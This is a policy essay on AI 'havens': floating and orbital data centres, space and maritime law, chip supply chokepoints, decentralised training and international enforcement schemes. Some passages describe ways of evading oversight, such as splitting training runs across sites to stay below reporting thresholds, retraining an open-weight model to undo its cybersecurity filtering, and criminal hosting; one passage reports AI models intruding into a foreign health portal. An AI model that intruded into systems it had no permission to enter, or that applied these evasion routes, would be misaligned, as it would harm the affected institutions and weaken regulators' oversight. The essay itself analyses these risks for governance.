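In 1978 a court in Cologne, Germany, used similar criteria to decide that Sealand was not a state. It held that a man-made platform was not part of the earth's surface and so could not be territory. It also found that Sealand's citizens had no common life, and said a state must do more than provide "casinos and places of entertainment". Grimmelmann finds the argument about territory somewhat strained, since people can live on concrete as well as on soil. But he thinks Sealand probably had too few people to count as a population, because usually no more than four lived there.

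The barge would have an even weaker claim to statehood than Sealand because, unlike Sealand, it can drift or be moved. Its population would be employees and guards, who would presumably go home when their contracts ended. A company could hire more people to live on board, but existing states would still have little reason to recognise the barge as a state.

Existing states have acted against several attempts to found a country on an artificial island. In the 1960s an American court blocked one off Florida, and Italy's highest administrative court upheld an order against the Republic of Rose Island, a platform about seven miles off the Italian coast. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V*, Grimmelmann also lists the Republics of Minerva and New Atlantis as failures. He notes that such failures have encouraged interest in "seasteading", building floating cities to try out new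 forms of government.

### The floating data centres of 2026

Several companies are developing floating data centres. TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) describes five projects and attributes the interest mainly to local residents' objections to the electricity and water that data centres use on land.

| Company | Planned size | Location | Reported progress |
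|---|---|---|---|
| Panthalassa, United States | 30 kilowatts on the test vessel; about 200 on the first commercial one | Open ocean, starting off Washington State | Test vessel nearly ready to sail in December 2026 |
| Mocean Energy, Scotland | About 500 kilowatts per float, in clusters of up to 100 megawatts | Far offshore; possible regions include Western Europe, Chile and Western Australia | Sea trial of a 10-kilowatt generator, completed in 2024 |
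| Mitsui O.S.K. Lines, Japan | One new or converted ship | Moored in port | Planned |
| Ocean Power Technologies and Stratum, United States | Existing prototype buoys | At sea, without a power cable to shore | Non-binding agreement in October 2026 |
| DeepGreen, United States | Tidal-powered units on the seabed | Off Maine and Alaska | Application for federal permits to study the sites |

Panthalassa, based in Portland, Oregon, has come closest to the open-ocean haven that Del Complex described. Its uncrewed steel vessels draw seawater up a pipe as they move with the waves. The water drives a turbine that powers chips on board, and a satellite link sends the results to shore. The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast* reports that the new test vessel, Ocean 3, is about 52 metres long and carries graphics processors, the type of chip that runs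 most AI models. The company plans to launch its first commercial version, Ocean 4, in 2027.

Fortune (2026) reported in May that Panthalassa had raised $140 million in a round led by the billionaire Peter Thiel. OPB's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026) covered the opening of the company's factory in Washington State in November. A month later, Panthalassa announced another $250 million in funding, which valued it at nearly $2 billion, according to Turoczy's *Portland’s Panthalassa raises $250M more for wave powered data centers* (2026).

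Mocean's plans are even larger. Its chief executive, Cameron McNatt, wants to install one gigawatt within five years, which would take about 2,000 floats of the planned size. The company has not yet tested a float anywhere near that size. Its 13-month trial produced electricity in waves up to 12 metres high, but output fell in calmer seas.

Shipbuilders are also interested. *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (Chernicoff, 2026) compares a project by the South Korean shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries and its partner Mousterian with those of Seatrium, Mocean and Atomarine. The designs range from modular 30-megawatt barges to 200-megawatt concepts. A 30-megawatt barge would have 1,000 times the power of Panthalassa's test vessel.

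### What the companies want to escape

None of the companies in the table appears to have cited AI regulation as a reason for going to sea. ESG Today's *Peter Thiel Leads $140 Million Capital Raise for Panthalassa* lists the problems that Panthalassa says data centres face on land: limited grid capacity, scarce cooling water, supply bottlenecks, slow permits and effects on local communities. Space Capital, an investor, mentions "international waters" when describing the company, but the obstacles it names are also land, permits, cooling and energy.

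Panthalassa does want to avoid some regulation, namely the slow permits that control where a company may build and what it may connect to the grid. These rules don't cover how a developer tests a model or who may use it. Another investor, Clay Dumas, says the main limit on growth will be the size of the factory, rather than access to land or a place in the queue for a grid connection.

Thiel has long supported seasteading and has backed Panthalassa since 2018 through his firm, Founders Fund (GeoGarage, 2026), so it is reasonable to ask whether he also has a political aim of weakening governments' control over computing. His history is little evidence of the company's purpose, which other investors support for ordinary commercial reasons.

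Several of the projects would also be easy for governments to regulate. A ship moored in a Japanese port would be as accessible to Japanese inspectors as a warehouse on the quay. DeepGreen has asked the American government for permission before even studying its sites, which suggests that it is not trying to escape regulation.

Panthalassa's legal position depends on how far from shore its vessels operate. Within 200 nautical miles of the American coast, the United States has the right to regulate energy production from waves, whether or not the equipment touches the seabed. The Jerusalem Post, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the vessels need no permit because they have no anchor or cable. That may be true of the permits for offshore drilling and undersea cables.

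The Foundation for American Innovation's *Compute on the High Seas* (2026) says the vessels are designed to work hundreds of miles from any coast and describes the strong, constant waves of the southern Pacific. At that distance, the coastal state's rights end and the flag state's law applies. American law would still cover Panthalassa itself. If the US government ordered it to stop serving a customer, its staff in Oregon could presumably cut the customer off over the satellite link that delivers the results.

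A foreign successor could be harder to control. A company in a lenient state might buy similar vessels, register them there and rent them to a developer that no American or European provider would accept. Other states could not normally board the vessels just because they objected to the models on them. They could still act against the developer and its customers on land, as they can with a data centre in a lenient country, so the vessels would give the company little legal protection beyond what the lenient state could already offer on its own soil.

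### Plans for data centres in orbit

Lackey told Wired magazine in 2000 that HavenCo would one day have servers on ships, on the Moon and on satellites. Putting servers on satellites is now a serious commercial proposal. In early 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, asked the US Federal Communications Commission to approve a network of up to one million solar-powered computing satellites. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reported in August that SpaceX was working with Nvidia on AI satellites with the computing power of a data centre.

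The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 chip in November 2025. The same month, Google announced Project Suncatcher and said it planned to launch two test satellites with the satellite company Planet by early 2027.

Companies proposing orbital data centres mainly want steady sunlight and a way to avoid the shortage of land and grid connections on Earth. But some observers fear that these data centres will also escape the law. In *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (JURIST, 2026), Vishal Sharma, a specialist in privacy and technology law, warns of "Legal Ghost Ships" that no court or regulator can reach.

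Sharma points out that a court cannot seize a server in orbit and a regulator cannot board it for an audit. If a satellite leaks the data of people in India, Indian privacy law may apply, but no space treaty obliges the United States to enforce it. He concludes that developers who move their models into orbit could put them beyond democratic control.

### What the Outer Space Treaty already requires

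Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space, so the satellite would not be in a legal vacuum. The United States, China, Russia and more than 100 other states have joined the treaty. Sharma himself accepts that the United States would have such jurisdiction over SpaceX's satellites.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. The "appropriate" state must authorise a company's activities and supervise them continuously. The United States does this partly through applications to the Federal Communications Commission, such as SpaceX's. Space law is stricter in this respect than the law on land, where no general treaty requires a state to approve and supervise every private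 data centre.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states from claiming any part of outer space, much as UNCLOS does for the high seas. A company therefore could not set up an orbital state by occupying a useful orbit. A state also keeps its authority over the satellites it has registered, despite the ban.

Suppose an American company runs a chatbot on a US-registered satellite, and the satellite exposes the medical records of patients in India. India can apply its privacy law to the company, fine the company's Indian business if it has one, and block the service at home. It cannot seize the satellite, just as it could not seize a server in Virginia. The United States can order the company's staff on the ground to hand over logs, delete the records or switch off the model.

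The US government's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 would have been just as effective if Claude Fable 5 had been running in orbit. So although Sharma describes a real difficulty for India, most of it does not come from moving the server into space.

### Inspection, liability and lenient registration

Space law leaves important questions open. The treaty does not define the "appropriate" state, so several countries could qualify if a company has its headquarters in one, its control centre in another and its satellite registered in a third. Nor does the treaty say what continuous supervision requires. A state might check that a satellite avoids collisions and uses the right radio frequencies without checking which AI model it runs.

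The clearest practical difference between data centres in orbit and on land is that those in orbit are harder to inspect. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets states visit one another's installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but it does not cover satellites in orbit. Even the registering state cannot realistically send an inspector to count the chips or copy a disk. It can examine the satellite before launch and demand records from the operator afterwards, but it may struggle to tell whether those records are complete.

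JURIST reports that Sharma's proposed remedy is to build secure monitoring software into the hardware to prove compliance to regulators on Earth. This could help if governments required it before launch, because nobody could easily add new hardware later. The software would also need to be very hard to deceive, since regulators could not visit the satellite to check a suspicious report. His other proposal, for the United Nations to set aside certain orbits as an "International Data Commons", would need a much wider agreement between states.

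Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state must pay for damage that its space object causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault, but the convention limits damage to death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. Its drafters were thinking of falling debris. Someone defrauded through a message written by a model in orbit would have a difficult case under the convention, and would probably do better to sue the company under ordinary law.

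The most serious gap arises when the state that registers the satellites does not want to supervise them. A company could incorporate in a lenient country and promise jobs or fees in return for registration. The country would still be responsible under international law for the company's activities, but other states could only protest, negotiate or put pressure on it. They would have no right to switch off the satellites themselves.

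Registering a satellite this way is harder than flagging a ship. Under the 1975 Registration Convention, only a "launching state" may register a satellite. A launching state is one that launches the satellite, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Lawyers disagree about whether a state "procures" a launch when one of its private companies buys a place on a rocket. If it does not, a lenient country with no launch site may not be entitled to register the satellite.

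The country that provides the rocket also has some control over the launch. If a company from a lenient state launches from Florida, the United States becomes a launching state too and shares liability for physical damage. American officials can review a foreign satellite before launch and refuse permission if it would endanger public safety, national security or foreign policy. They have not had to decide whether an unsafe AI model on board would justify a refusal.

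## What an offshore AI site would still depend on

A data centre in a lenient country or at sea still needs chips, electricity, internet connections, money and people, and most of these come from companies that other governments can regulate. This dependence matters more for training a frontier model, which takes a huge number of chips, than for running a downloaded model for criminals, which needs only one good server.

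### Who could cut off each input

| Input | Who controls it | How soon withdrawal would hurt | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | A few American designers, their Asian manufacturers and those countries' governments | Months to years, because installed chips keep working | Smuggled, second-hand or Chinese chips |
| Repairs and spare parts | Chipmakers, dealers, independent workshops | Weeks, as faults build up | A stock of spares |
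| Power | The host's grid operator, or fuel suppliers and the ports they use | Seconds for a grid connection, weeks for fuel | Waves, sunlight and batteries |
| Network links | Cable owners, satellite operators and the states that license them | At once for customers, later for training | Another operator; hard drives carried by boat |
| Payment | Banks and card companies | Days to weeks | Cryptocurrency |
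| Insurance | Marine insurers | When the notice period or policy ends | An obscure insurer, or none |
| Skilled staff | The staff themselves, and their home states | Weeks | Recruits from other countries |
| Customers | Their own governments | As soon as they obey a ban | Customers who ignore bans |

Grid power is hard to replace at sea. Diesel generators producing 14 megawatts would burn about 3,500 litres an hour, or 2.5 million litres a month, and every delivery would leave from a port whose government could stop it. Bryson Robertson, an energy researcher at the University of Victoria, told The Wall Street Journal that the cost of an undersea power cable can use up a project's budget before the technology is proven. TechSpot suggests that this is why most of the floating designs generate electricity on board. Wave power needs no fuel, but salt water corrodes the equipment and marine life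 grows on it, so the site would still need repair crews, who also depend on a port.

Large investors in an offshore AI site would care whether it was insured. Ports often ask ships for proof of insurance, and lenders seldom finance expensive equipment without it. Insurers usually want a classification society, such as Lloyd's Register, to certify that the vessel is sound. Some tankers carry sanctioned Russian oil with doubtful insurance, and an offshore AI site could operate the same way, but its owners could lose their whole investment if the vessel sank.

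An offshore AI site could accept cryptocurrency from its customers, but a shipyard or fuel supplier might insist on a bank transfer. Its engineers would still be subject to the laws of their home countries, which could prosecute them when they returned. Satellite operators could disconnect the site in minutes.

### Where the chips come from

Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips, is based in California. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Nvidia's main rivals, AMD, Google and Amazon, are also American and rely heavily on TSMC. Any one of these four countries could therefore disrupt the supply of new chips.

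Chips that already exist are much harder to control. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the world's Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips had the combined computing power of about 15.7 million Nvidia H100s. A site with 10,000 H100s would have less than 0.1% of that total.

Export controls have not kept Nvidia's B300 servers out of China, where they sell on a grey market. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the American price. Liu, in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*, reports that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300 chips linked to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*,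 reports that a vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians.

Enforcement raises chip prices. After a crackdown on smuggling, five-year-old servers with Nvidia's A100 chips tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026). High prices matter much more to a large site than to a small one. A B300 does roughly two and a half times as much training arithmetic as an H100, so matching 10,000 H100s would take about 4,000 B300s, or 500 eight-chip servers. These would cost $1.7 billion at the highest Shenzhen price, compared with about $300 million in the United States. Buying 500 servers would also be much easier to notice than buying one.

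Owners of banned chips can get them repaired without the manufacturer's help. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent Chinese workshops that salvage valuable components from dead circuit boards. An offshore site could send its broken chips to such a workshop if it could ship them there and back.

### Training with 10,000 chips at sea

Suppose a company wants to train a model in the open ocean on 10,000 H100s, the number Del Complex advertised for its barge. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so the site needs about 14 megawatts. Generating that much power would take 28 of the 500-kilowatt floats Mocean Energy plans to build, or 1,400 generators like the 10-kilowatt one it has tested.

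An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of this:

- 10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second
- 10^25 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^18 FLOP per second) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days
- 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second × 90 days = about 3 × 10^25 FLOP

A training run at the site would pass the EU AI Act's threshold for presumed systemic risk in a month, but would need more than nine months to pass California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Three months of training would use slightly more computing than Epoch AI associates with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leading models of 2023 and 2024. The resulting model would probably be better than those two because training methods have improved.

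The floating site would still have far less computing power than the largest data centres, which had about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 30 times as many. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The same run would take the floating site 24 years.

Breakdowns would slow the work further. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of problems with the chips or their memory, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*. At the same rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have an interruption about every five hours. Software can restart the run and switch to spare chips, but on an uncrewed float, nobody could replace a broken chip until a boat arrived.

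The 28 floats would also have to work as one computer. Servers in a data centre exchange tens of gigabytes per second, whereas a satellite link might carry a thousandth of that. A single large barge would avoid this problem, but it would need a much bigger power source than any wave generator yet tested.

### Hosting a downloaded model

A criminal group, such as a bulletproof host, might want to run a strong open-weight model for its customers. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good candidate. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that it was the highest-ranked open-weight model on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on how well models complete real users' tasks. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time.

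Moonshot tried to make the model less useful to hackers. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), it removed cybersecurity material from part of the training before publishing the weights, which lowered the model's score on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws from 90.5% to 81.0%. A buyer with suitable data could try to reverse this modest reduction with further training.

K3.1 Pro is built on Kimi K3 and is the same size, so it should need similar hardware. The easiest way to run Kimi K3 is on eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355X chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models. The model barely fits on a single B300 server. The group would need at least 16 of Nvidia's slightly older B200s. The cloud company Hyperstack has run Kimi K3 on 32 H100s.

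A group with less money could choose an older model. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* gives instructions for running that model on four B200s.

DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)* lists a monthly rental price, and Thunder Compute's *NVIDIA B300 Pricing* compares hourly rates from five providers in October 2026. The monthly figures below assume the group uses the chips continuously.

| Hardware | Listed price | Cost per month |
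|---|---|---|
| Eight B300s, rented by the month (DataPacket) | From $40,228 a month | From $40,228 |
| Eight B300s, rented by the hour (Thunder Compute) | $7.10 to $17.80 per chip per hour | About $41,000 to $104,000 |
| 32 H100s, rented by the hour (Hyperstack) | $64 an hour | About $47,000 |
| One B300 server, bought in Shenzhen (Ferreira) | Up to $3.4 million | None after purchase, except running costs |

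A ransomware gang that collects millions of dollars from its victims could afford any of these, and it could also rent the chips only when it needed them.

Getting the model to the site is easy. A connection of 100 megabits per second would transfer a 1-terabyte file in about 22 hours. The Kimi K3 files, which Hyperstack measured at 1,561 gigabytes, would take about 35 hours.

After that, serving customers would take very little bandwidth. In vLLM's fastest test, Kimi K3 produced 370 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for one user. That is about 12 kilobits per second, so the same 100-megabit connection could carry thousands of such conversations.

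One competent engineer could set all this up. The server would draw roughly 15 kilowatts, so even Panthalassa's 30-kilowatt test vessel could power it. But the group would have little reason to go to sea, because a server in a rented room would be cheaper, easier to repair and harder to find.

### Which havens are plausible

A haven for training frontier models is implausible without the consent of at least one major power. It would need hundreds of thousands of chips and around a gigawatt of electricity, and its owners could not hide it or replace its suppliers. A country with lenient rules could host such a site if the United States allowed the chips to go there, but the site would then depend on continued American approval.

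Training on 10,000 chips is physically possible, especially on land. A rich owner might do it for secrecy or prestige, or to build a specialised model that nobody else would publish. But it makes little business sense, because customers can download stronger general models for free.

A small haven for misuse is plausible, and chip controls can do little to prevent it, because one smuggled server would be enough and many groups could rent one under a false name. Investigators would be more likely to find the people who run the service, or the customers who pay for it, than to stop the operators from getting hardware.

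### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could try to avoid attention by splitting a training run among small sites in several countries. The main obstacle is communication between the sites. In ordinary training, chips update one another several times a second as the weights change, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains. Epoch AI calculates that with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model like DeepSeek V3 in the ordinary way would take 5,000 years.

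Researchers have found several ways to reduce this traffic. In one, called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then average their changes and start again from the same point. The DiLoCo paper reports that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which reduces communication by a factor of up to 500.

The sites can also send less in each exchange by rounding the numbers to a few bits or sending only the largest changes. Each site records what it left out and adds it to later updates, so small changes are not lost.

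Another approach splits the model itself across computers. Each computer holds a few layers and passes its results to the next, so a machine with too little memory for the whole model can still take part. Avraham and colleagues compressed these results to about a hundredth of their normal size.

These methods waste some computing. Epoch AI notes that spreading training across eight sites instead of one has the same effect as losing a third of the computing, and that 10,000 sites might need six times as much computing as one data centre to get the same result. By the same rule, the 28 floats would lose the equivalent of almost half their computing.

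*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest published decentralised training run. Participants trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and each participant was expected to have at least eight B200 GPUs. At least 70 contributed in total, with at most 20 in any one round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, which they had compressed by a factor of more than 146. The resulting model was broadly competitive with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

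By the usual estimate, training a model takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP for Covenant-72B. The 10,000 H100s could do that many in about 33 hours.

Avraham and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research reported a smaller run in July 2026 that used mostly consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days, 330 computers trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters, even though computers joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in a data centre. By the same estimate, it used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

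Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train xAI's Grok 4. Decentralised training had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. The two runs published in 2026 fall well short of that pace. Twenty-fold growth from the top of Epoch AI's range would have led to a run of more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026.

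Epoch AI thinks the techniques could work at frontier scale but doubts that volunteers and small companies will assemble enough chips this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, less than the hypothetical site's 10,000 H100s could deliver. A network as large as Bitcoin's, with about $30 billion of equipment, could train a frontier model. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and nobody has shown that a shared AI model could earn enough to do the same.

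### Why dispersed training weakens rules for data centres

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large data centres are an attractive target for regulation because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. If a law required data centres with at least 10,000 AI chips to report large training runs, a developer could instead rent 500 chips at each of 20 sites in five countries. It would still have 10,000 chips, but no site would have to report, and each government would see only a few medium-sized customers.

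Rules based on the total computing used in training, such as those in California and the EU, would still apply to the developer. But regulators would find it harder to detect an undeclared training run. Regulators might also struggle to decide who the developer was if hundreds of strangers had trained the model together.

Today's decentralised projects are easier to trace than this suggests. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage provided by Cloudflare, an American company. Pluralis operated the services that admitted computers to its training run and monitored the run. A government could have sent an order to either company. A group that wanted to hide would have to replace these services, which is possible but would make training slower and harder to coordinate.

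Large companies may also train a model across several sites, mainly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. Such a run could cross borders, but governments could hardly overlook sites of that size, and one company would be responsible for all of them.

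### Whether the chokepoints will last

Critics can reasonably object that all these controls are temporary. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If the computing needed for a given level of ability fell by two thirds each year, then in two years the 10,000-chip site could match a model that takes nearly 3 × 10^26 FLOP today. Old chips also stay useful. Someone was willing to pay $82,000 for a five-year-old server, and a haven that bought its chips before a ban could run them for years.

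Better methods also help the leading developers, who have far more chips to use them on. If the computing power used for frontier training keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow 25-fold in two years, while a site that cannot buy new chips will be limited to its stockpile. The site can keep running on those chips, but it will fall further behind the frontier.

This reply is convincing if the main worry is that a haven will build the world's most powerful model, but much weaker if the worry is a particular dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen. That ability remains dangerous even if better models exist elsewhere, and each year a smaller site could train a model that has it. For such risks, control over chips gives people time to prepare defences, as does the lag between closed and open-weight models.

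Chinese manufacturers could eventually become another source of chips for havens. They cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, which makes it harder for them to produce good chips in large numbers, but they may overcome this. A haven that used their chips would depend on the Chinese government instead of the American one. This might suit a developer trying to escape American law, but it would not protect one that both governments wanted to stop.

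## Agreements between states, and those that stay out

A state that cannot reach the source of a harm needs help from a state that can. International law already requires governments to give some of this help, although no international court has yet applied the requirement to AI. Several proposed agreements would expand this help, and each has to deal with countries that refuse to join.

### The duty to prevent harm to other states

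In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. The United States and Canada submitted the dispute to a tribunal, which held Canada responsible even though a private company ran the smelter. The tribunal ruled in 1941 that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, provided there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

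The Corfu Channel case extended the idea beyond pollution. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice nevertheless found Albania responsible in 1949, because nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge and it had not warned the ships. The court said every state has a duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

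Lawyers call this standard "due diligence". A state must take the steps that a reasonable government would take, given the danger, its knowledge and its resources. If it does so and harm still leaves its territory, it has not broken the rule.

A state's responsibility for cross-border harm from AI depends heavily on what its government knew or had reason to expect. In June 2026 the US government probably had no reason to expect an OpenAI model to enter an Australian health portal, but after that summer's accidents it had reason to expect similar intrusions. If another American model broke into a foreign ministry in 2027 and the US still required nothing of developers, the victim's government would have a much stronger claim. For the same reason, a state that finds a criminal AI service on foreign servers should send its evidence to the host government. Having a lenient law does not automatically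 breach international law, but a host government that ignores a detailed warning may be in breach.

Writing for MediaLaws, the legal researcher Francesco Paolo Levantino sees little difference between pollution, hacking and companies that violate people's data rights from abroad. In each case the home state has a duty to act. But Levantino notes that other countries never agreed to the EU's data protection law or its AI Act, so they have no general duty to enforce those laws. Italy could not accuse China of breaking international law just because DeepSeek ignored an Italian order.

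States also disagree about whether due diligence binds them online. In 2015, a United Nations group of government experts agreed only on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. France and Germany consider the duty binding, while Britain has said there is not yet enough state practice to establish it as a rule for cyberspace.

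Even a state with a good claim may have nowhere to bring it, because the International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China and Russia have none in force. Australia could protest or retaliate within legal limits, but it probably could not sue.

### Why the 2001 draft articles fit AI poorly

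In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted draft articles that turned the duty of prevention into procedures for hazardous activities. A state should require prior authorisation for such an activity, assess the risk to its neighbours, notify those likely to be harmed and consult them about precautions. The articles cover activities that risk "significant" harm, which means more than detectable but not necessarily serious. States have never made them into a treaty.

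The articles cover only activities that may cause harm abroad through their "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude the effects of monetary and economic policies, which can hurt other countries without any physical link. This wording also excludes most of the AI harms documented so far. A fuel leak from a data centre into a river would count, but a fraudulent message or a stolen database would not. Lawyers could argue about whether a model shutting down a foreign power station would count, since the damage would be physical but only data would have crossed the border.

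The procedures for notifying other states and assessing risks are also hard to apply to AI. A government that licenses a chemical plant can look at a map to see which neighbours to notify. But anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer's government would have to notify every state. Most governments also do not authorise AI training in advance, so there is no point at which an official would have to make the assessment.

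### Paying the victims

The duty of prevention does little for people who have already lost money. Tran compares ways of compensating victims of cross-border harm in other fields, and finds the most developed model in nuclear power.

Under the Paris Convention of 1960, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if it was not at fault. Victims claim only against the operator, a rule lawyers call channelling, so they do not have to work out which supplier made the mistake. They can normally claim only in the country where the accident happened. The operator's insurance pays at least the first €700 million, its state pays the next €500 million, and the member states together pay a further €300 million.

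If these rules applied to an AI accident that caused €1 billion of damage, the developer's insurer would pay €700 million and the developer's government would pay €300 million. If the damage were €2 billion, €500 million would be uncovered.

Tran also examines the no-fault schemes that Covax, the World Health Organization and UNICEF set up for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines. These schemes paid claims even in conflict zones and in countries with weak courts. However, vaccines protect the public, whereas AI companies mostly pursue profit. A publicly funded scheme for AI could leave taxpayers with the losses while the companies kept the gains, and it might also make developers less careful.

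The nuclear model would be hard to apply to AI, partly because states would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should be liable. A reactor has one wealthy operator, whereas a small firm in a poor country may build a harmful AI product using another developer's model. The firm could not pay for the damage, and the developer may have had no control over what the firm built. Poor countries might also be unable to provide the minimum insurance. Tran expects a workable system to combine strict liability, pooled funds, channelling and risk-sharing between states, but deliberately does not design an institution because rivalry between the United States and China makes agreement difficult.

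Some nuclear operators, including China's, are outside both the Paris Convention and its UN counterpart, the Vienna Convention. The international funds for oil spills deal better with outsiders, because companies that receive large quantities of oil in member states pay the levies, whatever flag the tanker flies. The funds can also compensate victims even if nobody identifies the ship. An AI fund could charge cloud companies or large business users in the same way. It could then compensate victims of an unknown operator, although the levy would not make that operator more careful.

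### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. Members would first agree on minimum standards for frontier models in civilian use. Each country would put the standards into its own law, and its regulator would license and check developers. The organisation would then decide whether the country's system was good enough.

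Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. After some lead time, a country might have to adopt these restrictions to keep its own certificate. Trager and colleagues argue that states would then have to coordinate to avoid punishing an offender, whereas normally they must coordinate to punish one, and each hopes that the others will bear the cost.

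GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* names aviation as one model for such a regime. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international standards. In January 2014 it downgraded India, which barred Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States, regardless of their own safety records. India hired more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015.

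An import ban would work much better against AI services, and against products with a model inside, than against everything AI had helped to make. Countries can enforce a ban on aircraft at airports, but a car carries no sign that its engineers used an uncertified model to write its software. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, faced the same difficulty. They banned imports of the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later of some products that contained them, but decided in 1993 that banning products merely made with the chemicals was not feasible.

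The threat of losing foreign chips and customers would be serious for a small country that depends on them. It would be much weaker against the United States, which controls much of the chip supply, or China, whose open-weight models are already used by businesses around the world. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could start and let others join later, but the group would have little power over the most capable models unless it included both the United States and China.

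### Listing countries that fall short

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering. It has about 40 members, but regional bodies apply its standards in more than 200 jurisdictions. Teams of experts from other countries evaluate each jurisdiction. A country with serious weaknesses goes on a "grey list" and gets an action plan. A few countries, including North Korea and Iran, are on a "black list", and the Task Force asks all countries to take measures against them.

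The Financial Action Task Force's standards are not a treaty, and it can list a country without that country's consent. The pressure to comply comes largely from banks, which check customers from listed countries more closely or drop them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

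The Task Force has used this pressure against havens. In 2000 and 2001 it listed 23 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, and by late 2006 it had removed them all. Nauru, a Pacific island state that had licensed hundreds of offshore banks, abolished them and came off the list in 2005. These new laws show that a small haven will change its rules when it needs foreign banks, though they do not prove that money laundering has decreased.

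An AI list could work in much the same way. Cloud companies in member countries would check customers from listed countries more carefully, banks would question payments to data centres in those countries, and chip exporters would apply for licences. This would hurt a country trying to attract developers with lenient laws, but it would have little effect on a country already under heavy sanctions, or on a bulletproof host using a false name in a country with a good reputation.

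### Inspection at the point of entry

Ports inspect foreign ships because some flag states do not inspect their own. European countries and Canada coordinate these inspections under a 1982 agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. They share the results, inspect ships from badly performing flag states more often, and can refuse entry to a ship after repeated detentions. The main shipping treaties also require members to give ships from non-member states "no more favourable treatment" than their own. A shipowner therefore gains little by registering in a country outside the treaties if the ship still has to call at strict ports.

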